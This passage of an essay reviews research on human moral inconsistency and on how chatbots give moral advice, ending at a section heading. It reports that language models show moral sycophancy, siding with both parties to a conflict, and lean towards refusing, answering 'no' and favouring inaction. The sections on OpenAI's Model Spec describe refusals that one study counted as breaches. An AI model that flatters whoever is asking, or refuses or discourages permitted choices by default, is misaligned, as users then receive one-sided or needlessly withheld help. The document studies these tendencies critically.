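In a 2023 study, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong measured how often people change their judgements. They gave 288 people, nearly all British, six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated the sacrifice from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), and again six to eight days later.

On average, 49 per cent of participants changed their rating of a dilemma, but only 14 per cent moved from one side of the midpoint to the other, with a range of 8 to 20 per cent across the six dilemmas. The average reversal was about 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale, so the reversals didn't come only from people near the midpoint. Still, almost half of the participants never reversed a judgement.

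Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgements about sacrificial dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two general questionnaires about morality, even though philosophers design these dilemmas to be difficult. An advisor that asked users for their general principles would therefore not obviously get steadier answers than one that asked about cases.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also looked for signs that people had changed their minds for a reason. If they had, their new judgements should have lasted, so the researchers invited the participants back for a third round and analysed the answers of 241 of them. People who had reversed a judgement between the first two rounds were more likely than others to reverse it again. About 16 per cent of participants reported that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind about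 at least one. These people accounted for only 19 per cent of the reversals between the first two rounds. Some people may have had reasons they later forgot, but most of the reversals don't look like moral progress.

### Who should get the kidney?

In a sacrificial dilemma, a person decides whether to intervene, whereas an advisor usually compares several possible actions. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, used a task closer to the advisor's, in which participants chose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of two experiments, the researchers analysed answers from 52 people who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order each time.

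In one easy pair, the first patient would gain 20 years of life instead of 10, had one elderly dependent instead of none, would be able to work and was less overweight. Both had waited five years. Participants chose the first patient 99.7 per cent of the time. In one hard pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. They also differed in weight and working hours. Participants chose the first patient 53 per cent of the time.

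Boerstler and colleagues define a person's stability on a pair as how often she made her more common choice, so the lowest possible score is 50 per cent. Average stability was at least 99 per cent on each of the three easy pairs and between 86 and 88 per cent on the hard ones. Someone answering by coin toss would average about 59 per cent over twenty answers. People's answers were therefore far from random, but given the spread of scores, two answers by the same person to a hard pair would conflict about one time in five. Only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

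The easy pairs required little or no trade-off between considerations. In two of them, one patient dominated the other. In the third, the less popular patient was ahead only in working hours, to which people gave little weight. Participants became less consistent when they had to trade one consideration against another. This suggests that the daughter would reliably choose no change over occasional visits, because no change dominates that option, but would waver between the care home and the live-in carer.

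The researchers also trained a separate statistical model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6 per cent of pairs on average. Some of the disagreement arises because models trained on sixty answers are imprecise. When the researchers generated answers from a fixed priority order, the models still agreed on only 88.6 per cent of pairs. More than half of the disagreement might therefore have appeared even if nobody's framework had changed.

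Models of different people agreed on 73.4 per cent of pairs, only slightly less often than models of the same person. This comparison probably understates how much people agree with themselves. The researchers trained the models of different people on all of each person's sessions, with up to ten times as many answers, so errors from small samples affected those models less.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, used a similar task, this time with eight features per patient, and studied 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. About two-thirds of those who passed the attention checks completed fewer than three, so the 404 may not be typical. Participants departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, depending on the pair, and more often when there were more trade-offs. Models trained on the least stable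 participants' answers predicted their choices less accurately, and the errors increased over time. An advisor that recorded a user's framework only once would have the same problem.

### Noise, indecision or a change of mind

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain much of the variation. In the larger experiment by Boerstler and colleagues, participants had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back fewer than 2 times in 100. They also took longer on the hard pairs when they answered against their usual choice. For the pair that divided people most evenly, those answers took about 14 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for the others.

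Close calls explain more of the variation in people's answers. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, then used those weights to calculate the priority that person gave each patient. In hard pairs, a person's answers varied more when the two patients' priorities were closer. This finding is partly circular because the estimates drew on the repeated pairs, so a person who chose each patient half the time would tend to get a small gap as a result. The later study estimated the weights from other pairs only and still found that people were less stable when the estimated gap was small.

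Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed twenty Americans about the same kind of choice. Six were uncertain or lacked confidence in their judgements, and some wanted more information about the patients. Someone who makes different assumptions about the missing facts on different days will give different answers even if her values stay the same. Four changed their minds while explaining themselves. One had dismissed working hours but then used them as a sign of a patient's quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". Many said that weighting features best described how they decided, but they could say only which features counted for more, not by how much. So an advisor that asks for weights may be asking people for numbers they don't have, even when they like the method.

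These studies don't show exactly how much of the variation each cause explains, but they suggest that reasoned changes of mind account for a minority of it, perhaps a fifth of the reversals, and that much of the rest comes from choices between nearly equal options. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that some participants may have been indifferent. Someone who considers two patients equally deserving can pick one on Tuesday and the other on Wednesday without changing strategy.

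If participants were indifferent between the patients, a small improvement for one of them, such as an extra month of life, should settle the choice. Participants whose answers still varied might regard the patients as incomparable, or might not know which had the stronger claim, but both are compatible with a stable moral framework.

People also varied for different reasons. In the study of 404 people, some relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. Those who considered more features were less consistent on average. Consistency is therefore a poor measure of judgment, because a person could be consistent by considering only waiting time. A researcher can't tell from choices alone whether a participant who drops a feature has realised that it is irrelevant or is just tired.

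### Could an advisor make people more consistent?

People who judge inconsistently may still benefit from a consistent framework. A shopkeeper who adds up the same bill three times and gets three different totals needs a calculator, and her mistakes don't show that the bill has no correct total.

Liu and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that the instability comes from how the brain represents values, which an external device can't change. But a calculator doesn't change the shopkeeper's brain either, and it still helps if she uses the result. A better objection is that the bill has a correct total whatever she thinks, whereas people dispute whether the daughter's conflict between safety and autonomy has a correct answer.

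Giubilini and Savulescu have a reply that doesn't depend on a correct answer already existing. They want the advisor to help users reach reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles and her judgements about cases fit together because she has adjusted each in light of the other. Narrow reflective equilibrium requires this fit within one moral outlook, while wide reflective equilibrium also requires weighing that outlook against others. Giubilini and Savulescu think most people can't balance competing principles without help, and that surprising advice would prompt them to try.

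Suppose the daughter enters Monday's weights and is appalled when the advisor recommends the care home. She might realise that she had given her father's autonomy too little weight, and raise that weight. Or she might decide that her reaction was mostly guilt, and keep the weights as they are. In either case, her principles and her judgement would fit together better. Her inconsistency would then not be an objection to using the advisor, because the process starts from it.

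Testing principles against a person's judgements is a good reply to the claim that an advisor needs a stable framework from the outset, but it works only if those judgements last long enough to test against. If a person's judgement changes by Wednesday and changes back on Friday, she will revise the weights she gives her principles each time. She could rely only on judgements that stay the same when she repeats them, but these mostly concern easy cases. Boerstler and colleagues point out that hard cases reveal the most about how a person decides, and they are also where answers vary most.

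The method may also have more than one result. The daughter could end up giving autonomy a high weight or a low one, and either could fit her revised judgements. The result might depend on which case the advisor showed her first. The advisor would then have helped her form a stable framework, which could be valuable, rather than find one she already had.

### Accepting the advice that suits

Liu and colleagues doubt that surprising advice would prompt much reflection. A user's decision to accept or reject each recommendation is subject to the same biases that the advisor is supposed to correct. They expect motivated cognition, the tendency to accept information that fits one's outlook and attack information that doesn't. They cite studies in which people were more willing to act on an AI system's verdict when it agreed with their existing moral and political views. An advisor that learned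 from which recommendations its user accepted would make this worse by offering more of what she liked, and Liu and colleagues fear that it would end up as a kind of "self-reinforcing cheerleading".

A user can also choose her advice by choosing her advisor. Sartre remarked that if his student consulted a priest, the student would already have a fair idea of what the priest would say. Someone who picked a Catholic or utilitarian advisor would be in much the same position.

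They add that a user needs to know what good advice is before she can recognise it, which would make the advice largely redundant. This claim is too strong. A student can often follow a proof she couldn't have found, and the daughter could recognise that a fee would leave her brother in debt as soon as the advisor pointed it out.

Motivated acceptance is a more serious problem, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that people construct their values as they go along. Someone who keeps rejecting whatever conflicts with her outlook must have an outlook that lasts from one recommendation to the next. If she has no lasting outlook, the danger is instead that she will adopt one from the advisor.

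Recent experiments make that second danger look realistic. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), shifts in moral judgement after short conversations with a chatbot were still present 14 to 16 days later. Only 47 people, with an average age of 22 or 23, completed the follow-up, so the size of the effect is uncertain. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) makes a similar claim about language models that researchers have given a particular moral outlook. Its first experiment followed 124 people in three rounds. Some discussed twenty dilemmas with such a model in the second round, and all judged the dilemmas alone two weeks later.

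If advice can change people's values and the change lasts, users don't simply accept what suits them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong could reasonably expect a reasoned change of mind to persist, but a change may also persist because the chatbot was persuasive, which makes persistence weaker evidence of good reasoning. To tell whether the daughter has reached reflective equilibrium or merely adopted the advisor's outlook, someone would have to examine her reasons, and perhaps check whether another advisor could talk her out of them just as easily.

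### Does a feature always count in the same way?

Liu and colleagues suggest that moral particularism fits human psychology better than a fixed framework does. Particularists think that a feature can count in favour of an action in one case and count for nothing, or even against it, in another, whereas Ross thinks that even an outweighed promise counts for something. For a particularist, the father's wish to stay at home might matter a great deal if it comes from love of his garden, and not at all if it comes from a delusion that all nurses are poisoners.

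Some participants in the kidney interviews made judgements that a weighted sum of independent features can't represent. Two thought that a patient's children should count only if the children or the patient were young. Another gave waiting time more weight when the two patients were otherwise similar, and a fourth cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. In these cases, the weight of a feature depended on other features or on whether it passed a threshold.

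However, general principles can also explain the interviews. "A patient's children count if they still need a parent" is a general rule with a condition, and "use waiting time when little else separates the patients" is a rule for breaking near-ties. The interviews are good evidence against simple weights but weak evidence for particularism, which requires that no manageable set of rules can specify when a feature matters.

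Particularism also can't justify the variation in the repeated choices. A particularist expects different verdicts on different cases, but in these experiments only the patients' order on the screen changed. If waiting time was decisive between two patients on Tuesday, it should have been decisive between them on Friday, unless the participant had learned something in between or thought either choice was permissible.

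If particularism is right, a programmer should make the advisor respond to each case as a whole. Liu and colleagues thought that predicting a person's priorities in every possible situation would take something like artificial general intelligence. That may be true of perfect prediction, but Delphi already judged actions without asking its users for weights. Its judgments changed with the wording, which suggests that dropping the fixed framework would not remove the instability.

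## What do language models do when moral values conflict?

Delphi was trained specifically to judge actions, but people can now take the same questions to a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. These chatbots are language models, which developers train first to predict text and then, through fine-tuning, to behave as helpful assistants. They answer moral questions without anyone specifying how to weigh the conflicting values. Asking the same question in another way might produce a different verdict, but a user who gets a clear answer may assume that the model has found the best option.

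### Answering no to both questions

Suppose a user is on an important call when her roommate has a serious problem. She could ask a chatbot "Should I leave the call and help?" or "Should I stay on the call instead of helping?" Her options are the same either way, so a chatbot that answers no to one question should answer yes to the other.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" however the question was phrased. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* lists the four main models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. One experiment used everyday dilemmas adapted from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reversing the question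 changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

Such a model might say no when the daughter asks whether to move her father into the care home (A), and no again when she asks whether to leave things as they are (B). Someone who believes in genuine moral dilemmas could accept both answers by holding that every option is wrong. But such a belief can hardly explain the result, because few people think that helping a roommate and staying on a call are both wrong.

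The models also preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did, a tendency called omission bias. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that they favoured inaction whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. In questions about helping others, such as whether to quit a job you hate that does a lot of good, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant making a change or carrying on as before. The models chose it about half the time when it meant making a change, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

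To find where the biases came from, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The version without fine-tuning did not, and neither did Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. This evidence comes from one family of models, but it suggests that the omission bias works like a default of keeping things as they are. A programmer might deliberately choose that default for an advisor that can't rank the options, but nobody seems to have chosen it here.

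### How steady are newer models?

Tests of models from 2026 are more encouraging. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro clinical cases in which values conflicted. The researchers reworded the phrases that expressed each value, changing between 20 and 100 per cent of the words, and asked for each decision ten times. Decisions changed sharply only when the researchers reversed the content, for example by making a patient prefer the other treatment.

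*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) found something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each model gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of ten pairs of reworded scenarios, though ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate. Neither study's result shows that the bias towards "no" has gone, because both studies reworded the description of a case, and the bias appears when the question itself is reversed.

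Larger changes in presentation still affected verdicts in a study of slightly older models. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B on 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum. The models had to assign fault to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts, which is within the range of 4 to 13 per cent that changed when the models were asked the same thing again. Retelling the story from a different point of view, without the forum's vocabulary, changed 24.3 per cent.

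Not all of those changes are mistakes. A sensible friend also discounts a first-person account somewhat, because the teller has an interest in looking good. The effect of the instructions is harder to defend, because they contain no information about the case. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to another part of the prompt, or gave the dilemma with no instructions. Verdicts under the two structured versions matched 67.6 per cent of the time, and only 35.7 per cent of cases got the same verdict under all three.

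The lower figure probably overstates the problem. Without instructions the models wrote free-form advice, which another model sorted into categories, and two human readers applying the same categories agreed only 66 per cent of the time. The sample also represented each kind of verdict equally, including "no one at fault", which was the least stable. Still, developers who put the explanation before the verdict probably don't think of this as a moral decision, even though the order can change who gets the blame.

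Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that merely renaming two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral judgements could not be upheld. This is a reason for caution about *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, a 2025 study that put the Moral Machine's crash dilemmas to 52 models. It found that the larger models came fairly close to people's preferences, such as saving more lives, but that updating a model did not reliably bring it closer.

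### Steadier without being better

A developer could train a model to give more consistent moral verdicts. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026) describes an attempt to do this by rewarding a model for the quality of its moral arguments. Reordering the options reversed the model's verdict in 14.3 per cent of pairs of highly ambiguous scenarios before training and in 6.6 per cent after.

The researchers also measured moral sycophancy, here the tendency to side with whoever is telling the story. They presented the same conflict from each party's perspective and counted how often the model sided with both. The rate fell only slightly, from 45.3 to 44.0 per cent. If the daughter and her brother each described their quarrel about the live-in carer to such a model, it could support both of them, even if the order of the options had no effect on its answers.

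A few worked examples in the prompt did better than the training. Four examples chosen for the purpose reduced reversals to 2.1 per cent and sycophancy to 26.8 per cent. Four random examples also reduced reversals, to 4.3 per cent, but sycophancy rose slightly, to 48.8 per cent. So it seems fairly easy to make a model stick to an answer, but harder to make that answer independent of who is asking.

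### Three hundred thousand forced trade-offs

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave, and those rules can conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had language models write requests in which the two values in each pair conflict. In one request, doing the task as asked conflicts with what is good for the business. A user about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs.

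The researchers then collected answers from twelve models: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Another model scored each answer on both values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). To measure disagreement, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and used the larger one. They counted 1.5 or more as high, a threshold that six scores of 6 and six of 3 would just reach.

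Of about 300,000 distinct scenarios, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 divided most of the models. These figures don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to be divisive and rewrote many of them so that the user already strongly favored one side.

Zhang and colleagues infer that disagreement between models reveals faults in the written rules. The best evidence comes from the five OpenAI models, which share one rulebook, the Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, itself one of the five, judged whether each answer complied. The judges faulted all five answers in 0.7 per cent of the scenarios where the five models largely agreed, and in 9.7 per cent of those where they disagreed most. If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no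 answer that follows them. In one such case, refusing a request broke the instruction to "assume best intentions", and fulfilling it broke the rules on safety.

The two instructions are consistent until someone makes a request that brings them into conflict, which is a practical case of Ruth Barcan Marcus's point about moral codes. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the judges agreed only moderately about which answers complied. Any two of them gave the same judgement between 68 and 77 per cent of the time. At least one answer also passed in about nine in ten of the scenarios where the models disagreed most.

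Zhang and colleagues also count it as a fault in the rules when very different answers all comply, because the rules then don't separate "optimal" answers from "suboptimal" ones. Their example supports this. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused, but some also suggested safer ways for her to protect herself. The fuller answer is better than a bare refusal because it is at least as safe and more helpful, just as no change (B) is better than occasional visits (D) in the care example. But in other cases the answers may differ because each gives priority to a different legitimate value. A rulebook that permits both answers is then incomplete only if we assume that one of them must be best.

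### Is there a default framework?

Each model could have a settled outlook even if the models disagree with each other. The traditional test uses two dilemmas. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the trolley's path. A utilitarian should approve of both actions. Deontologists, who believe in duties that hold even when breaking them would have better results, usually object at least to the push.

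*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (December 2025) reports how two OpenAI models responded when asked for advice on each dilemma 1,000 times.

| | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trolley | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| o1-mini, trolley | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| o1-mini, footbridge | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

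The second model, which works through a problem before answering, looks much more utilitarian, but the first, GPT-4o, barely favors either answer to the trolley problem. If two people had asked it the question, there would have been about a one in four chance that one would hear yes and the other no. Its answer was effectively random. Choosing at random may be reasonable when neither option is better, but each user would have seen only one verdict and could not have known that the other was almost as likely.

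Models' answers to other dilemmas suggest a different outlook. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (January 2026), ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet tended to choose the deontological option in everyday dilemmas, while their answers to medical ones were mixed. When a model said it had no moral preferences, the researchers told it to pick an option. Forcing a choice, as the Moral Machine survey also does, produces a preference whether or not one existed before.

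The omission bias makes these results harder to interpret. In both trolley dilemmas, obeying a rule against killing means doing nothing, so a model that simply prefers inaction would give the same answers as a deontologist. Cheung and colleagues could tell the two apart because some of their dilemmas required an action to keep a rule, and the models still favoured inaction. Some of the apparent respect for duties in other studies may also be a preference for inaction.

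Madur asked each model to name the moral framework behind each verdict, and at least 75 per cent of the labels were "utilitarian" or "deontological". Gemini 3 Flash labelled about 59 per cent of its verdicts utilitarian, while GPT-5.5 chose "deontological" more often than any other model, for 41 to 45 per cent of its verdicts. But the models had to choose among five named theories and "other", and none of the five was pluralism. The labels were also less stable than the verdicts. Switching on a model's reasoning mode, in which it works through the question before answering, changed between 1 and 9 per cent of verdicts and between 9 and 19 per cent of labels. If a model can name a different theory and still reach the same verdict, the theory probably did not produce the verdict.

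On 79 of Madur's 100 scenarios, all five models gave the same verdict when answering without reasoning. On the other 21, they agreed little more than chance would predict. Reasoning seemed to increase agreement on these 21, raising the average number of agreeing pairs of models from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway, because Madur selected these scenarios for the models' disagreement when answering without reasoning. Across all 100 scenarios, agreement was almost the same with reasoning as without.

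### Which values the models mention

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) examine the reasons behind moral verdicts as well as the verdicts themselves. They took 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum, each judged by an average of 32 people, and asked ten models for the same number of judgements on each. They then compared the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of each model's answers that did.

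The models matched people's judgments well when people agreed with each other. When people were almost evenly split, OpenAI's models were off by about 34 percentage points on average. The models often settled on one answer in these cases, usually "acceptable". If half the forum approves of what someone did and a model approves 84 times out of 100, its users will think the case is much clearer than it is.

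The explanations showed a similar pattern. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 groups. The ten most common groups made up 81.6 per cent of the models' mentions and 35.2 per cent of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's.

The comparison is a little unfair because it sets one model, asked many times, against a crowd. A single forum member who wrote 32 comments on the same dilemma would probably repeat herself too. A panel of several models came closer to the human judgements than any one model did, which fits this explanation. But a narrow outlook matters more in a popular chatbot than in one person, because the chatbot's answers reach millions of people. The spread of opinion on the forum shows only that a confident verdict does not reflect agreement. The dilemmas may still have right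 answers, since half the people could be mistaken.

A chatbot's values also depend on who is talking to it. IBM Think's *The AI ethics illusion* describes a study in which Anthropic analysed more than 300,000 conversations with Claude that involved subjective questions. The researchers identified 3,307 values in Claude's answers, including clarity, professionalism, honesty and harm prevention. (Zhang and colleagues drew their pairs from this list.) Claude usually supported the values that users expressed and often repeated their terms. It strongly resisted users in about 3 per cent of conversations, mostly when they asked for something that broke the usage rules.

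A chatbot that infers a user's values from how she describes her problem may just give her the conclusion she was already leaning towards, though it may look like the advisor that Giubilini and Savulescu wanted.

### Advice about changing religion

Two studies from May 2026 tested chatbots on religion, where users' frameworks differ widely. Neither had been peer reviewed by September, according to Brown's *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (2026).

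In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) told twenty models that a lifelong member of one religion felt drawn to another, and asked for their thoughts. The prompts covered all 182 ordered pairs of fourteen positions, including atheism and agnosticism. GPT-5.4 rated how encouraging each answer was on a seven-point scale, and a check against six human raters showed close agreement.

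Every model treated some conversions differently from their reverse. On average, the models were more favourable to joining Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism than to leaving them, and the opposite held for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured Buddhism, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 disfavoured it. The Claude models tended to discourage conversion in general, and the others tended to encourage it.

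Israelsen and colleagues rightly stop short of calling this asymmetry a bias. If one group shuns members who leave and another doesn't, an advisor who cares about the user has a principled reason to treat joining them differently. It is harder to think of a principle that explains why the advice about Buddhism should depend on which company's chatbot the user opens.

In the other study, *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026), Wingate, Carty and colleagues asked 27 models 150 questions about matters such as forgiveness, marriage and addiction. Only about 8 per cent of the answers mentioned religion, even though a mention of prayer or meditation counted. In a survey, 1,125 Americans had said on average that an answer to such questions would "maybe" refer to religion.

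The size of this gap means little, because the researchers started with 343 questions and kept the 150 where people and models differed most. The survey also asked about a conversation between two ordinary people, who might know each other's beliefs. The scoring may be unreliable too, since Wingate and colleagues present an answer from GPT-5.4 as an example with no religious content, although it suggests talking to a "spiritual advisor". But the low rate of religious references across all 27 models suggests that they share a secular default, and a religious user who wants advice within her own framework would have to ask for it.

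### Scoring the reasons

Most of these experiments record a verdict and compare it with another one. If several answers to a dilemma are defensible, that comparison misses what separates a good answer from a bad one. *MoReBench* (2025) scores the reasoning instead. It pairs 1,000 moral scenarios with more than 23,000 expert-written criteria for what a model's reasoning should include or avoid. In the care example, a criterion might be that the model considers whether the father is competent to decide for himself. A response recommending the care home and one recommending the live-in carer could both score well.

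A list of criteria suits a pluralist better than a single correct label does, but someone still has to weight the criteria to produce a score, for example by deciding whether overlooking the father's competence is worse than overlooking the family's debts. A model can also learn to mention every consideration on the list without any of them affecting its recommendation.

Researchers at Google DeepMind raise the same worry in a 2026 paper that IBM Think describes. They want tests of "moral competence", which means giving appropriate answers because of the morally relevant considerations, and they think existing tests reward answers for sounding right. One way to test for moral competence is to change one detail of a case at a time. The advice should probably change if the father's dementia makes him unable to decide for himself, but it should not change if only his name does. The 2026 clinical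 study made both kinds of change, and its three models did well. A model could pass such a test even if no single answer is best, because the test measures which changes to the case alter the model's answer.

### What high ratings show

In a study by Dillion and colleagues (2025), Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from "The Ethicist", a column in *The New York Times* by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Maximilian Maier, one of Cheung's co-authors, mentions this result in an interview with Dolan and warns that an answer can seem compelling without being sound.

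Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* reports a similar comparison by Christian Terwiesch and two colleagues at the Wharton School. In a blind test, participants preferred ChatGPT's advice to Appiah's 59.6 per cent of the time. In a further study, people who had been reluctant to take advice from a chatbot became more willing after seeing how good its reasoning was. Terwiesch's latest paper on the subject came out in 2026, but the blind test was run in 2023 with a chatbot from that year.

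Even if readers can recognise good moral advice, their preference for one of two answers doesn't show that it is better than every alternative, and two in five of the Wharton preferences went to Appiah. The ratings also cover the whole text, including its tone and clarity. Well-written cases for the care home and for the live-in carer could both be rated highly, although the daughter can't follow both. Appiah attributed the result to the model's persuasiveness and its grasp of a "cultural average". Advice close to the average of what people think will please many readers, whether or not the question has one right answer.

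Readers who see one answer also can't tell whether the model would have said the opposite if they had reversed the question. Maier thinks this is why developers missed the bias towards "no", since they commonly fine-tune models on people's ratings of single answers. A better test of whether readers share a ranking would be to show them the strongest case a model can make for each option. If they still agreed on one, that would be some evidence of a best option, or at least of a common view about it.

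### What the developers' rules ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic do not tell their models to find the one best answer to every moral question. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which Zhang and colleagues tested, includes principles such as "assume an objective point of view" and "don't have an agenda", and requires models to be able to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Anthropic gives more detailed guidance on ethics in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. It asks Claude to stay uncertain between moral views, giving each as much weight as the arguments for it support, rather than adopt one fixed framework. On divisive political questions, Claude should be balanced and, by default, not volunteer its own opinion.

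The measured behaviour often differs from this. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 told an undecided voter who asked for a one-sided recommendation to vote for Joe Biden. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and Zhang and colleagues consider these refusals a breach of the rule about presenting all opinions. That case is less clear, because models should also be factually accurate under the Model Spec, and refusing can be a reasonable way to resolve the conflict between the two requirements.

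Some of the failures may be unavoidable. When asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one OpenAI model stressed fairness and another stressed the market. The judges found that both had departed from an objective point of view. Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be no neutral position on such a question, since any recommendation puts one value first. A model could describe both positions and recommend neither, but the user may need a recommendation to set a price.

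Claude's constitution is harder to compare with the experiments, because most of them demand a single verdict, and a model divided between two views can't express that by choosing one. Free-form answers are more informative. In the study of conversions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told a Jewish user drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses that the organisation had "serious documented problems". That is an honest warning if the problems are a matter of fact, but a lapse from balance if they are contested. Models and their developers have to decide which is the case before they can apply any rule about contested questions.

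Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in either company's document. They suspect that the secular default emerged from training without anyone deciding on it, and they would prefer an explicit policy. A developer could, for example, have a chatbot offer religious guidance only to users who ask for it. Believers might object, but they would at least know who made the choice and why.

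## How can a machine give moral advice without naming one best action?

A machine can give useful moral advice even if no option is best, but it has to do more than describe every side of the question, because that alone would leave the user roughly where she started. Unlike a machine that has to act alone, an advisor doesn't need a rule for choosing between the care home (A), no change (B) and the live-in carer (C), because the daughter will make the choice herself.

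One design takes the same inputs as Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor, the user's values and the facts, but returns every option the user could defend, unranked, with the main reasons for and against each. It needs two tests for excluding options. The first is dominance, which excludes occasional visits (D). But an undominated option may still be wrong. No option dominates the care home, yet perhaps nobody may force a competent man to move there. The second test must therefore be a standard for which options are defensible, and someone has to supply that standard.

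### Showing, following or matching people's views

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. They call the set of reasonable answers the "Overton window", borrowing the political science term for the range of policies the public considers acceptable at a given time. Developers may remove some answers for other reasons, such as safety.

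"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" distinguishes three ways in which a language model could be pluralistic. An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A steerable model answers from a perspective that someone has chosen, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a single value. A distributional model gives each answer as often as some population would.

Suppose 50 per cent of a country's adults would choose the live-in carer for the daughter's father, 30 per cent would leave things as they are and 20 per cent would choose the care home. An Overton pluralistic model would describe all three options to everyone who asked. A distributional model would recommend the carer to about 50 per cent of users and the care home to about 20 per cent, and no user could tell that others had received different advice. Distributional pluralism therefore seems a poor basis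 for advice. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it for uses such as simulating a population or testing a survey before running it.

Steering suits a user who already knows her outlook, and comes closest to what Giubilini and Savulescu wanted. It works less well if her outlook has gaps. To handle these, *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment* (Rao, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a developer or user write an ethical policy into the prompt. The policy lists moral principles in order of priority, but may leave some unranked. If it is too vague to settle a case, the model should indicate this instead of choosing.

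Their main example is Monica, who did most of the work on a research paper after her friend Aisha fell ill. Aisha now asks to be first author, because otherwise she may not get a place on a PhD programme. The policy "loyalty over objective impartiality" applies to many cases but may settle few of them. A policy that names Aisha and the norms of scientific publishing would settle this case but hardly any other. The daughter has the same difficulty. "Safety before autonomy" doesn't specify whether a small gain in safety justifies a large loss of autonomy, and she would have to decide between A and C herself before she could write a policy precise enough to choose between them.

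A model may also follow a policy badly. When Rao and colleagues told ChatGPT that Monica cared more about other people's well-being than about professional duties, it wrote that she might consider giving Aisha first place, then argued that Monica should keep it herself. That was an early model, but GPT-4 followed the policies almost perfectly in their small experiment.

### How much of the range do models show?

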